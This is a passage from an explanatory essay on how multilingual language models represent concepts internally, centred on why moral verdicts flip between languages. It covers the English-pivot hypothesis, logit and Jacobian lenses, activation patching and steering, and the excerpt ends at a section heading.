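# Shared internal representations in multilingual language models and what their agreement on moral questions shows

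## How a language model turns a question into an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts well which piece of text follows any given passage. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most are multilingual, so one program with one set of parameters answers questions in English, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and many other languages. The models learn these languages from very unequal amounts of text. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) notes that English dominates the training text of most modern models.

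The answers in all these languages may come from one shared computation, or each language may have its own. Some researchers compare a model's answers to the same question in different languages. Others follow the numbers that the program computes between the question and the answer. Studying moral questions requires both methods, because nobody has an undisputed list of correct answers to check the model against.

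### A dilemma in English and Chinese

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) opens with the story of a man who has been dating a recovering addict for six months. She is pregnant, and his wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she takes a paternity test. A language model condemned the parents' ultimatum when it evaluated the story in English, but supported the parents when it evaluated a standard Chinese translation. In the researchers' analysis, the model's reasoning emphasized the unfair difference in power between the parents and the girlfriend in English, and protecting the family line in Chinese.

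Whether the parents acted wrongly is a normative question, one about how people ought to behave, rather than a factual question about how things are. The model's answer to a normative question, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", is its verdict. A flip is a change of verdict on the same question when only a language condition changes. That condition may be the language of the story or the language in which the model reasons before it answers. Li and colleagues designed the experiment behind this example to vary the two separately.

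The paternity test is one example of a wider pattern. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a University of Michigan team asked 13 models the same moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and the answers differed substantially between languages. The models generally matched human judgments best in English, even when those judgments came from Chinese sources.

### From text to verdict

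Nearly all of today's assistants share the same basic design, the transformer, and turn a story into a verdict in much the same way. Li and colleagues put the story into a fixed prompt that asks whether its author acted wrongly and requests "Y" or "N" with an explanation. The program first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model splits text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

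The program then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. At this stage the English and Chinese stories share very little, because they consist of different tokens, each with its own vector. Any similarity between the English word "pregnant" and its Chinese counterpart has to come from what the model learned in training.

A stack of layers then revises the vectors, one layer after another. The vector that the model holds at a given token after a given layer is a hidden state. (Many papers use the term "residual stream" for the series of hidden states at one token.) Dumas and colleagues write one step of the revision like this:

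$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state at token $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the function layer $j$ computes. The plus sign means that each layer adds to the old state instead of overwriting it, so each hidden state equals the token's starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of this research, points out that information can therefore persist through the stack while later layers transform it step by step. The addition also lets one hidden state carry several things at once, such as what the story is about and which language the reply should be in.

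The formula also shows that the state at token $i$ depends only on that token and the ones before it. Most layers have two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens, so the state at "test" can include information from "parents" or "pregnant" earlier in the sentence. The second, a small network that works on each token separately, transforms the information gathered there. Barez and colleagues report that it often supplies factual knowledge as well.

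*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. A story of 300 tokens would therefore produce about 39 million numbers, none of them labeled.

To give an answer, the model uses the last hidden state at the last token, the only position that can draw on the entire question. A final step turns that state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

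$$p(t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only "Y" and "N" are serious candidates, with scores of 2.1 and 1.9. "Y" then has a probability of about 55 per cent. If the Chinese version of the story moves the scores to 2.0 and 2.1, "Y" falls to about 48 per cent. Li and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, a setting at which a model outputs its most probable token every time, so a shift this small would be enough to reverse the verdict. A fall from 98 per cent to 60 per cent, which is a far bigger change inside the model, would leave the verdict where it was. A flip is easy to count, but the count alone gives no idea of how far the model moved.

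Each run of the model produces one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Many recent models use this loop to write out their reasoning before they answer. By the time such a model produces "Y" or "N", its input contains both the story and the reasoning it has written, in whatever language it used.

### Four tools for studying hidden states

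Researchers have four main tools for finding out what hidden states contain and what they do.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from hidden states alone, for example whether the text describes a wrong act. **Activation patching** copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see which part of the answer changes. A **steering vector** is a direction, scaled to a chosen strength, that researchers add to hidden states to shift the model's answers one way. **Ablation** removes a component or a direction to see whether the model depends on it.

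Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching, the least obvious of these, with a small example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researchers run the Colosseum sentence again, but at one layer and one token they replace the hidden state with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer. The two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one small respect, so the researchers can trace a difference in the answers to it. To test a moral question, researchers could copy a state from the English run of the paternity story into the Chinese run and check whether the verdict changes.

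A probe reads a hidden state without changing it, as does the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into words. Patching, steering and ablation change the hidden state, and the model continues its computation from the changed state.

Only tools that change something in a model's computation can support a claim about causes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusals from the hidden states of one layer, this shows only that refusal is decodable at that layer. The layer may not have produced the refusal, since earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both its hidden states and the refusal. Similarly, in the paternity test, a probe might find "wrong" in the same place in the English and Chinese runs when it has only detected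 that the story describes a quarrel. Researchers can exclude that kind of explanation only by changing the hidden state and checking whether the verdict changes.

Interventions can also mislead, though less obviously. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention shows that a change at this point alters the output under the conditions tested, but does not prove that the researcher has found *the* mechanism. Removing part of a hidden state also requires putting something in its place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, notes in its background discussion that the options include zeros, an average and a value from another input, and that results depend on the choice. The same discussion cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, not the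 one that normally carried the information.

A patch that has no effect is even harder to interpret. The relevant information may sit elsewhere, as Lincroft and colleagues infer. But the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the model may instead have several redundant routes to the same answer, or that the transplanted state may not fit its new surroundings. I would not conclude much from one null result. The textbook's standard is that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to examples that the researchers had set aside.

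### Agreement where no answer key exists

Cross-lingual agreement is the share of questions on which a model gives the same verdict in two or more languages. With two languages, if 20 per cent of verdicts flip, agreement is 80 per cent. With more languages, the figure depends on the counting method. If a model answers "wrong" in five languages and "acceptable" in the sixth, ten of the 15 possible language pairs agree, or 67 per cent. If the researcher instead compares every other language with English, four of the five comparisons agree (80 per cent) when the differing language is Hindi, and none agree when it is English. If the researcher requires the same verdict in all six languages, the question counts as a failure in both cases.

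Recent models can score high on such measures. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), researchers had models assess candidate answers to exam questions in English and 22 other languages, then compared each judgment with the English one. GPT-6.1 matched its English judgments 97.8 per cent of the time on average, the cheaper model Jev 93.4 per cent and Qwen 85.7 per cent. Those questions have an answer key, though, so correctness could be checked without using agreement as a stand-in.

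The paternity test question has no answer key, so checking whether a model's answers agree is an attractive substitute. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the general reasoning for models that outperform the people checking them, such as programs that evaluate chess positions. A checker who cannot tell whether one answer is right may still know how two answers should be related. The simplest such relation is invariance, which means that inputs with the same meaning should get the same output. A translated question is an obvious candidate for this test, which requires a translation but no moral expert.

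If a question has one right answer, a model that answers it differently in two languages must be wrong at least once, but matching answers may both be wrong. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports that one model used as a judge was most consistent across languages on a set of exam questions, yet it was right there only 56 per cent of the time. On a set about choosing the ending of a story, it was right 74 per cent of the time but much less consistent. The two sets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that higher consistency does not always come with higher accuracy.

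The consistency framework assumes that a correct answer exists even if nobody knows it, but people dispute whether many moral questions have one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will regard a different verdict in Chinese as proper adaptation to a different culture rather than a mistake. Even then, users have reason to complain, because they receive different verdicts without knowing it.

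The usual statistics also assume that a model's answers in different languages are the judgments of separate raters. Fu and Liu (2025) used this approach in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that several raters would reach by chance; 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the chance level. The average was only about 0.3 for a group of models that included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3, according to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Treating each language as a rater is fine for measuring consistency, but it is a problem when someone takes a high score as confirmation, as they might take the agreement of six doctors, because all the answers come from the same parameters.

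If the model had condemned the parents in Chinese as well, the agreement score would have gone up by one question, however the model reached the matching verdict. It might have formed a single judgment in hidden states that both languages share, with only the wording differing. It might have converted the Chinese story into something close to English, reached the verdict there and translated it back into Chinese. Or it might have reached the same verdict through a separate computation for the Chinese text.

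## English as an internal pivot language

The English pivot hypothesis holds that models process other languages through an internal state that is English or closest to English. If it is right, a model given the Chinese version of the paternity story processes it by way of English. The hypothesis is a natural guess because so much of the training text is English, and researchers had already found that models often answer better when prompted to translate the question into English first. In 2023 a journalist at the Estonian outlet ERR wrote that the machine "thinks in English" and translates the conversation into Estonian only at the last moment.

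In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) were, as far as they knew, the first to look inside a model for the use of English as a pivot language.

### The logit lens

Their main instrument was the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. ("Logit" is the technical name for a token's score.) A model normally scores tokens from its last hidden state alone, but hidden states have the same length after every layer, so a researcher can put an earlier one through the same final step. For one layer, the procedure is:

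1. Run the model on a prompt and save the hidden state at the last token after the chosen layer.
2. Rescale that state with the normalization that the model applies before its output step.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is high when the hidden state points in a similar direction to that token's row.
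4. Turn the scores into probabilities with softmax.

In symbols, with $h^{(j)}$ for the hidden state after layer $j$ and $U$ for the unembedding matrix:

$$p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(j)})\right)$$

Repeating this for every layer gives a series of provisional next words. In one of Wendler and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". The last layer correctly ranks 花 first. Some layers earlier, the lens gives "flower", an English word that is in neither the prompt nor the reply.

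### Three phases in Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. They used the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. English made up 89.7 per cent of the training text and Chinese only 0.13 per cent, though that still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

The logit lens outputs tokens, and some tokens are common to several languages, such as "an" in English, French and German. The researchers therefore searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, whose English translations are also single tokens. For these words, they could measure the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English translation at every layer.

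The researchers built three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt lists four words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth word without one. The repetition task has the same layout with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy. In the cloze task, the model fills in the missing word of a short description, such as "ball" for something used to play soccer and basketball. The last two tasks used 139 Chinese words, and they repeated the work with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

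In the 70B model's translations into Chinese, they found three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. The distribution over the 32,000 tokens had an entropy of about 14 bits, where 15 bits would mean that every token was equally likely.
- In layers 41 to 70, the entropy fell to one or two bits, about as much uncertainty as between two to four equally likely candidates, and the English word dominated.
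- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The smaller models went through the same sequence, as did Mistral-7B, from a different developer, and Llama-2-7B when it translated into Estonian. Estonian is so poorly represented in the vocabulary that only one of the 99 test words was a single token. The English phase appeared even when a model only had to repeat a French or German word, which requires no English.

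The exception was Chinese repetition, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word or before it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary explains this, because the detour through English seemed weaker in languages where more words had their own token. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian words.

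### What an English word in the middle layers could mean

Llama-2 may translate through English. On this account, the model converts "fleur" into "flower", processes "flower" as if it had been the input, and translates the result into Chinese. The best evidence, which is not conclusive, is that English comes first and the target language last across almost every task, model size and language. If the model handled moral questions this way, it would lose anything in the Chinese story that English words express badly.

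Wendler and colleagues argue for something else. They think that the middle layers work with concepts, which belong to no language but lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training. Their evidence is a quantity they named token energy. It measures how well a hidden state $h$ lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how well those rows line up with one another:

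$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{t,t'}\cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row for token $t$ and $v$ is the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A hidden state equal to the row for a typical word would score about 100 per cent. In the 70B model the score stayed around 20 per cent throughout the English phase, so most of the hidden state pointed in directions that have no effect on the choice of the next token. A model that had reduced everything to the word "flower" would not need those directions, but they can hold the context, the target language and other information that later layers need.

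I find this convincing against the crudest version of the translation account, but the contrast is weaker than 20 against 100 suggests. Token energy reached only about 30 per cent in the last layers, when the Chinese answer was already settled. The measurement also shows only that the model uses the remaining directions. The idea that they hold concepts is an interpretation, and Wendler and colleagues say they understand little about the structure of this space.

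The English may be an artifact of the lens. Softmax turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. If the state in the middle layers gave "flower" a score of 12 and 花 a score of 9, and all other tokens scored much lower, the lens would show English at 95 per cent, although the state favoured it only moderately. The lens can also only show things that have a token, and English has more whole-word tokens than other languages.

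Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the evidence for an English pivot depends on the probing method. They applied three methods to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and up to 27 languages. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, first passes each state through a small correction that researchers train separately for each layer to predict the last hidden state. The third fits a cluster to each language's hidden states at a given layer, then identifies which cluster a new state falls into, without using the vocabulary.

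With open-ended questions in languages other than English, the logit lens put much more probability on English than the other two methods, which favoured the languages of the task. The gap between the logit lens and the clusters was widest between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method picks up a different aspect of the same computation and that none directly reveals a single internal language.

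Each of the three methods can also bias the result. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may replace an English-looking state with the Chinese answer that comes later. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The clusters might reflect the script or topic of the text as well as its language, though the results held up across school subjects. The cluster method sometimes assigned a state to a language other than English that wasn't part of the task.

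The lens probably inflates the share of English, but it can't account for all of it. Bayazit and colleagues used the same lens on Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus, three increasingly multilingual models, and the English signal shrank from each model to the next. The signal must therefore depend partly on the model.

### From single words to sentences

Wendler and colleagues used prompts with one obvious next word. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, instead studied open-ended writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B each generated 720 sentences. For every word, the researchers used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent had appeared in the model's intermediate layers.

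In the generated sentences, the lens often showed English words for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it seldom did so for prepositions and articles. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, for example, the lens showed English words for "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but not for "du" or "le". In one Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared in the hidden states several tokens before Llama wrote the Dutch verb "kweken".

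The share of words that passed through English also varied by model. In Mandarin it was 71 per cent for Gemma, 69 per cent for Mixtral, 55 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for Aya. Schut and colleagues point to the training data, listing 23 training languages for Aya and only English for Gemma. Differences in the models' vocabularies don't seem to be a sufficient explanation. Mixtral uses an average of 3.5 tokens for a Mandarin word from their list and 1.3 for an English one, which might push it towards English. But Gemma uses only 1.4 tokens for the Mandarin words, and they passed through English slightly more often than in Mixtral.

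These percentages do not show how often the model relies on English, because a word counts as passing through English if its English equivalent appears among the decoded tokens, whether or not the model uses it. When a word is spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, the decoded token could belong to either.

The result on function words may also depend on what one counts. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) added up the probability that the lens gave to all English function words, not only to the translation of the next word. With English as the source language and Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, that probability rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. Russian and Chinese script stayed rare until layer 24. Activation patching showed similar timing, and the paper interprets the middle layers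 as defaulting to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, a default the model later overrides. An English source text might itself encourage English words, so these figures are weak evidence about a model that starts from a Chinese story.

Schut and colleagues changed hidden states as well as reading them. To build a steering vector for a topic such as animals, they took the hidden states for sentences about the topic and subtracted those for a contrasting set of sentences. They made a version of each vector in each language, then added one to the hidden states while a model completed a prompt in, say, French. A second vector encouraged the model to keep writing in French. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and was not repetitive or nonsensical.

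Vectors from English sentences generally steered the model better than vectors from other languages, including the one it was writing in. The size of this advantage in practice is less clear. Schut and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wu and colleagues in which English steering was only comparable to steering in the target language or slightly better.

Schut and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal concept space, in which vectors from every language should work equally well. I don't think it refutes Wendler and colleagues, who claimed a shared space that lies closer to English. In such a space, English sentences could easily give the cleanest estimate of a concept's direction. The steering vectors fit this description. Vectors for the same concept from different languages were fairly similar, particularly in the early middle layers, but each kept a component specific to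 its language.

The two teams disagree about what a shared representation has to look like. The steering result rules out a representation that is equally close to every language, but it is compatible with one that is only used for every language. The distinction matters less for a moral verdict than one might expect, because either way the Chinese story would reach a region of the model shaped most by English text.

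### Models with less English in their training

If concepts lie near English words because a model was trained mostly on English, they should lie near different words in a model trained on a different mix of languages. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama-2 was trained mostly on English, Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

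The researchers used 166 sets of matching words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. They chose words that Chinese and Japanese write differently, because the two languages share many characters. For words longer than one token, they multiplied the probabilities of the successive tokens.

| Model | Training text | Middle layers, Japanese answer | Middle layers, Chinese or French answer |
|---|---|---|---|
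| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then 100 billion tokens (90% Japanese, 10% English) | English and Japanese | English and Japanese, usually more English |
| LLM-jp | 300 billion tokens (50% English, 50% Japanese) | mostly Japanese | Japanese for Chinese, English for French |

LLM-jp is the most informative of the three models. In its middle layers, the lens showed more Japanese than English when the model was producing a Chinese word, and more English than Japanese when it was producing a French one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such a model has two internal languages and uses whichever is closer to the target language. Swallow did not follow this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, as Japanese was more prominent when the target was French. The researchers suspect that odd pairings in its training data are the cause,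 but they could not check.

They also tested whether a model's intermediate predictions reflect the culture associated with its internal language. One question, in Japanese, was which month the school year begins in Japan. The correct answer is April. In Llama-2, the lens showed "nine", for September, when American schools usually start, and "four", for April, appeared only in the late layers. "Nine" appeared in one layer of Swallow and in no layer of LLM-jp.

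This is the closest result in these experiments to the paternity test, because the hidden states seem to have carried an American assumption as well as an English word. But it is only one question, and Llama-2's final answer was correct. A question about a school calendar has a correct answer that the late layers could supply. The experiment doesn't test whether they would also correct an English-influenced judgment about what parents owe a pregnant girlfriend.

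Work on newer models mostly supports the link with training data. *OpenSeal* (2026), a project on Southeast Asian languages, compared two 7-billion-parameter models on a Chinese cloze task, one trained only on parallel text (passages paired with their translations) and the other on multilingual text. Both went through an English phase around layer 24 that persisted throughout training, but English was generally weaker in the multilingual model. Training on translations does not seem to remove the English phase.

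The middle layers can also shift away from English when the question is in English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to three models as they worked on an English set of hard science questions. Qwen-3 and a Swallow model showed many Chinese tokens, and CAT-Thinking showed mostly Japanese ones from the early layers on. The paper describes the lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence, so I would treat the counts as tentative. Still, a better summary of the lens results is that the middle layers favour the languages a model knows best, with English first among them in most models, because "multilingual models think in English" is too general.

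### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens has a more basic problem than its bias toward English. It decodes hidden states from intermediate layers as if they came from the final layer, which assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. Later layers may transform that direction before it affects the output. The error is small in late layers, but in earlier ones the lens often produces noise, which may be one reason Wendler and colleagues could decode nothing from the first half of Llama-2.

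In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026, researchers studying Anthropic's Claude models proposed a correction, the Jacobian lens. Suppose that someone nudges one number in the hidden state at layer 30. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the numbers in the final hidden states, at the same token and at later ones. A table of all these effects, for every number at layer 30 and every number at the end, is a Jacobian matrix. The researchers average this table over token positions and over a thousand prompts, so that the peculiarities of any one text wash out. The result is one matrix $J$ per layer, and the lens multiplies the hidden state by it before the usual output step:

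$$\mathrm{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J h)\right)$$

The formula converts the hidden state into the form in which it would, on average, affect the final layer, and then reads off the tokens. If $J$ is the identity, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens also finds interpretable words at depths where the logit lens does not. In roughly the first third of the layers, both give noise. The Jacobian lens measures the effects of changes to the hidden state, whereas the tuned lens learns to match the model's eventual output, so the Jacobian lens is less likely to skip an intermediate step.

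The researchers also tried prompts in other languages, including one that asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). Claude answered 大 ("big"), and in the middle layers the lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged, Claude's answer changed to 长 ("long"). So the model was using the direction that the lens labels "big". This is one example, though similar swaps on 50 two-step factual questions redirected the answer in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

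Another experiment used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. With a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The directions the lens can identify seem to matter for answering questions about a text and much less for writing in its language. This difference might also explain why Schut and colleagues found English representations behind nouns and verbs but rarely behind articles, although nobody has tested the connection directly.

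Answering a moral question is presumably more like answering other questions than like continuing a text fluently. The English-labelled directions could therefore matter for moral verdicts even though they make up a small part of the hidden state. For a typical concept, the part that the lens can express accounts for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the concept's representation.

The label is less reliable than the intervention. The lens uses averages over a sample of text, and He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Readout Prism* that the language of this sample can determine which words the lens outputs. They fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to identical hidden states in Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt, whereas two lenses fitted on different samples of the same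 language did so on at most 10 per cent of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses gave different top tokens on up to 87 per cent of prompts.

In the experiment with 小, the swap shows that Claude used a particular direction to reach its answer, but not that the direction is English. A lens built from a different sample might have given the same direction a Chinese name. The thousand prompts resembled the text that models train on, which usually includes a lot of English. The same doubt applies to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to list the words associated with an assistant's persona across languages.

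He and colleagues also looked for what the disagreeing lenses had in common. They broke down each token's row in the unembedding matrix into features that many tokens share, so that a word and its translation can have a feature in common. At one layer of Qwen, the English and German lenses drew mainly on the same feature for 81 per cent of prompts. For the English and Chinese lenses on Ministral, the figure was up to 78 per cent. The lenses often produced different words for largely the same content, which fits a concept shared across languages better than an English word that the model later translates. Lenses can't settle the question because their output is always tokens, so researchers have turned to patching, which lets them move a concept from one language's run into another's without naming it.

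## Representations that are the same in every language

A language-neutral representation is an internal state that carries a concept in the same form whatever language expressed it. If a model has one for pregnancy, the English word "pregnant" and its Chinese counterpart 怀孕 start as different hidden states, become nearly identical in the middle layers, and separate again near the end, where the model has to produce a word. Convergence alone can't distinguish this account from the English pivot hypothesis, which also predicts it. Under the pivot hypothesis, the middle state is the one the English word would produce, while a language-neutral state belongs to no language, though it may lie closer to some languages than to others.

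Removing the English would separate the two. Suppose that a hidden state in the middle layers is the sum of a part that carries the concept $C$ and a part that carries the language $\ell$:

$$h = z_C + z_\ell$$

If the concept part is language-neutral, the model would still translate the French "fleur" into Chinese after a researcher deleted everything specific to English. If the model instead pivots through English, that deletion would also remove the concept, and the translation would fail.

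A model might also have a separate version of every concept for each language, with no common form. Deleting English would then leave French and Chinese intact, just as it would if the concepts were language-neutral. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can average the states for one concept over several languages and check whether the model can still use the result.

| Test | English pivot | Language-neutral | Separate version in each language |
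|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the English part | Every language fails | Only English suffers | Only English suffers |
| Average one concept over several languages | The average works | The average works | The average is a muddle |

Researchers have run the averaging test. The closest results to the deletion come from models whose training text was not mostly English.

### Moving a concept between translations

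Dumas and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, one of the models in which the logit lens had shown an English phase. Each prompt gave five words with their translations, then a new word and an opening quotation mark, so the model's next token had to begin the translation. They paired a source prompt, which asked the model to translate a German word into Italian, with a target prompt, which asked it to translate a French word with a different meaning into Chinese. The German word might mean "book" and the French word "lemon".

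They saved the hidden state at the last token of the source prompt after one layer, copied it into the same place in the target run, and let the model finish. They did this for each of the 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, with 200 pairs of prompts. Each time they recorded the probability of "book" and "lemon" in Italian and in Chinese. They counted every suitable word in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so "magasin" and "boutique" both counted as French for "shop".

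| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese (柠檬), as without the patch |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian (limone) |
| About 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian (libro) |

The last token of both prompts is a quotation mark. Up to layer 11, its hidden state seems to encode little more than that an answer comes next. Replacing this state in the French-to-Chinese prompt with the one from the German-to-Italian prompt therefore doesn't change the answer, because the later layers get everything else from the French-to-Chinese prompt. By layer 12 the state also encodes the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the meaning of the German word, so the model takes "lemon" from the French prompt and gives it in Italian. From about layer 17 the state encodes the German word's meaning as well, and the answer no longer depends on the French-to-Chinese prompt.

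The researchers tested their interpretation of the early layers with source prompts made of random words in random languages, which had no correct answer. Patching layers 0 to 11 from these prompts left the translation intact. When they shuffled the characters of the source prompt, so that it no longer had the layout of a translation exercise, the correct answer became very unlikely.

In Llama-2-7B, the output language reaches the last token before the concept does, and the model can combine the language from one run with the concept from another. The range of layers in which only the language changes was smaller in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that those models work out the language and the concept at closer to the same time.

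### Averaging a concept over several languages

One of the four combinations, "book" in Chinese, never appeared. This was the source concept in the target language. To produce it, Dumas and colleagues patched at a different token. They replaced the hidden state at the French word for "lemon" in the target prompt with the one from the end of the German word for "book", at a chosen layer and all later layers. The model answered with the Chinese word for "book" with high probability, as long as the patch began no later than layer 15. Patches that began later had no effect because information from the word had already reached the last token.

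Two explanations fit this result. The concept and the language may be independent, so that the German word produces a state for "book" in general, which the model then expresses in Chinese. Or they may be entangled, so that the German word produces a state for something like "German book", which the model then translates from German to Chinese. With six languages, a model with independent concepts needs six routes from concept to word, one for each output language, while a model with entangled concepts needs 30, one for each ordered pair of languages.

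To decide between them, the researchers patched in an average. They used five source prompts for the same concept, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and with Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. If concept and language are independent, the average of $k$ such states is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

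and the concept part comes through unharmed. If they are entangled, the average is a mixture of "German book", "Dutch book" and so on, which matches nothing the model has learned to translate, and the probability of the right Chinese word should fall.

The probability rose when the researchers averaged over several languages, an effect they compare to a majority vote. Words are ambiguous in different ways in different languages. The German "Schloss" means both "castle" and "lock", but the Spanish "castillo" means only the building, so an average of the two would point more clearly to "castle". A control supports this explanation. When the researchers averaged over five different sets of example words but kept the languages fixed as German and Italian, the probability did not increase, so the benefit came from the variety of languages.

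One of the five source words was already in Chinese, the language of the answer, which weakens the result slightly because it may account for part of the gain. The researchers repeated the test with other languages, and a further experiment also helps address this. They patched averaged states into a prompt that asks for a dictionary definition instead of a translation. To get English definitions, they averaged over prompts that contained no English. By an automatic measure of sentence similarity, the definitions Llama-2-7B wrote were about as close to BabelNet's as those it wrote when given the English word, or closer.

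Averaging over languages also improved translation in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The definition experiment gave similar results in Aya and in Gemma 2 2B.

This is strong evidence against a separate version of each concept for each language, but much weaker evidence against an English pivot. If Llama-2 converted all five source words into the English "book" in its middle layers, the five states would share it, and their average would work just as well. Leaving English out of the prompts doesn't rule this out, because under the pivot hypothesis the model supplies the English itself.

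The equation also treats language as a part that can vary separately, and Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tried to isolate that part. For each of 19 languages, they averaged a model's hidden states over English exercises and over the same exercises in the other language, then subtracted one average from the other. Because the content is the same, the resulting vector should mostly represent language. They then gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in the other language, and added that language's vector to the hidden states, in many cases only those of the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematical problems, averaged over 12 languages, rose from 61.0 to 65.9 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent when random vectors of the same length were added. Shifting the hidden states in the language direction evidently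 left the content of the examples usable, as the equation implies, but an accuracy gain of a few points is only indirect evidence for the equation.

### Facts and opposites

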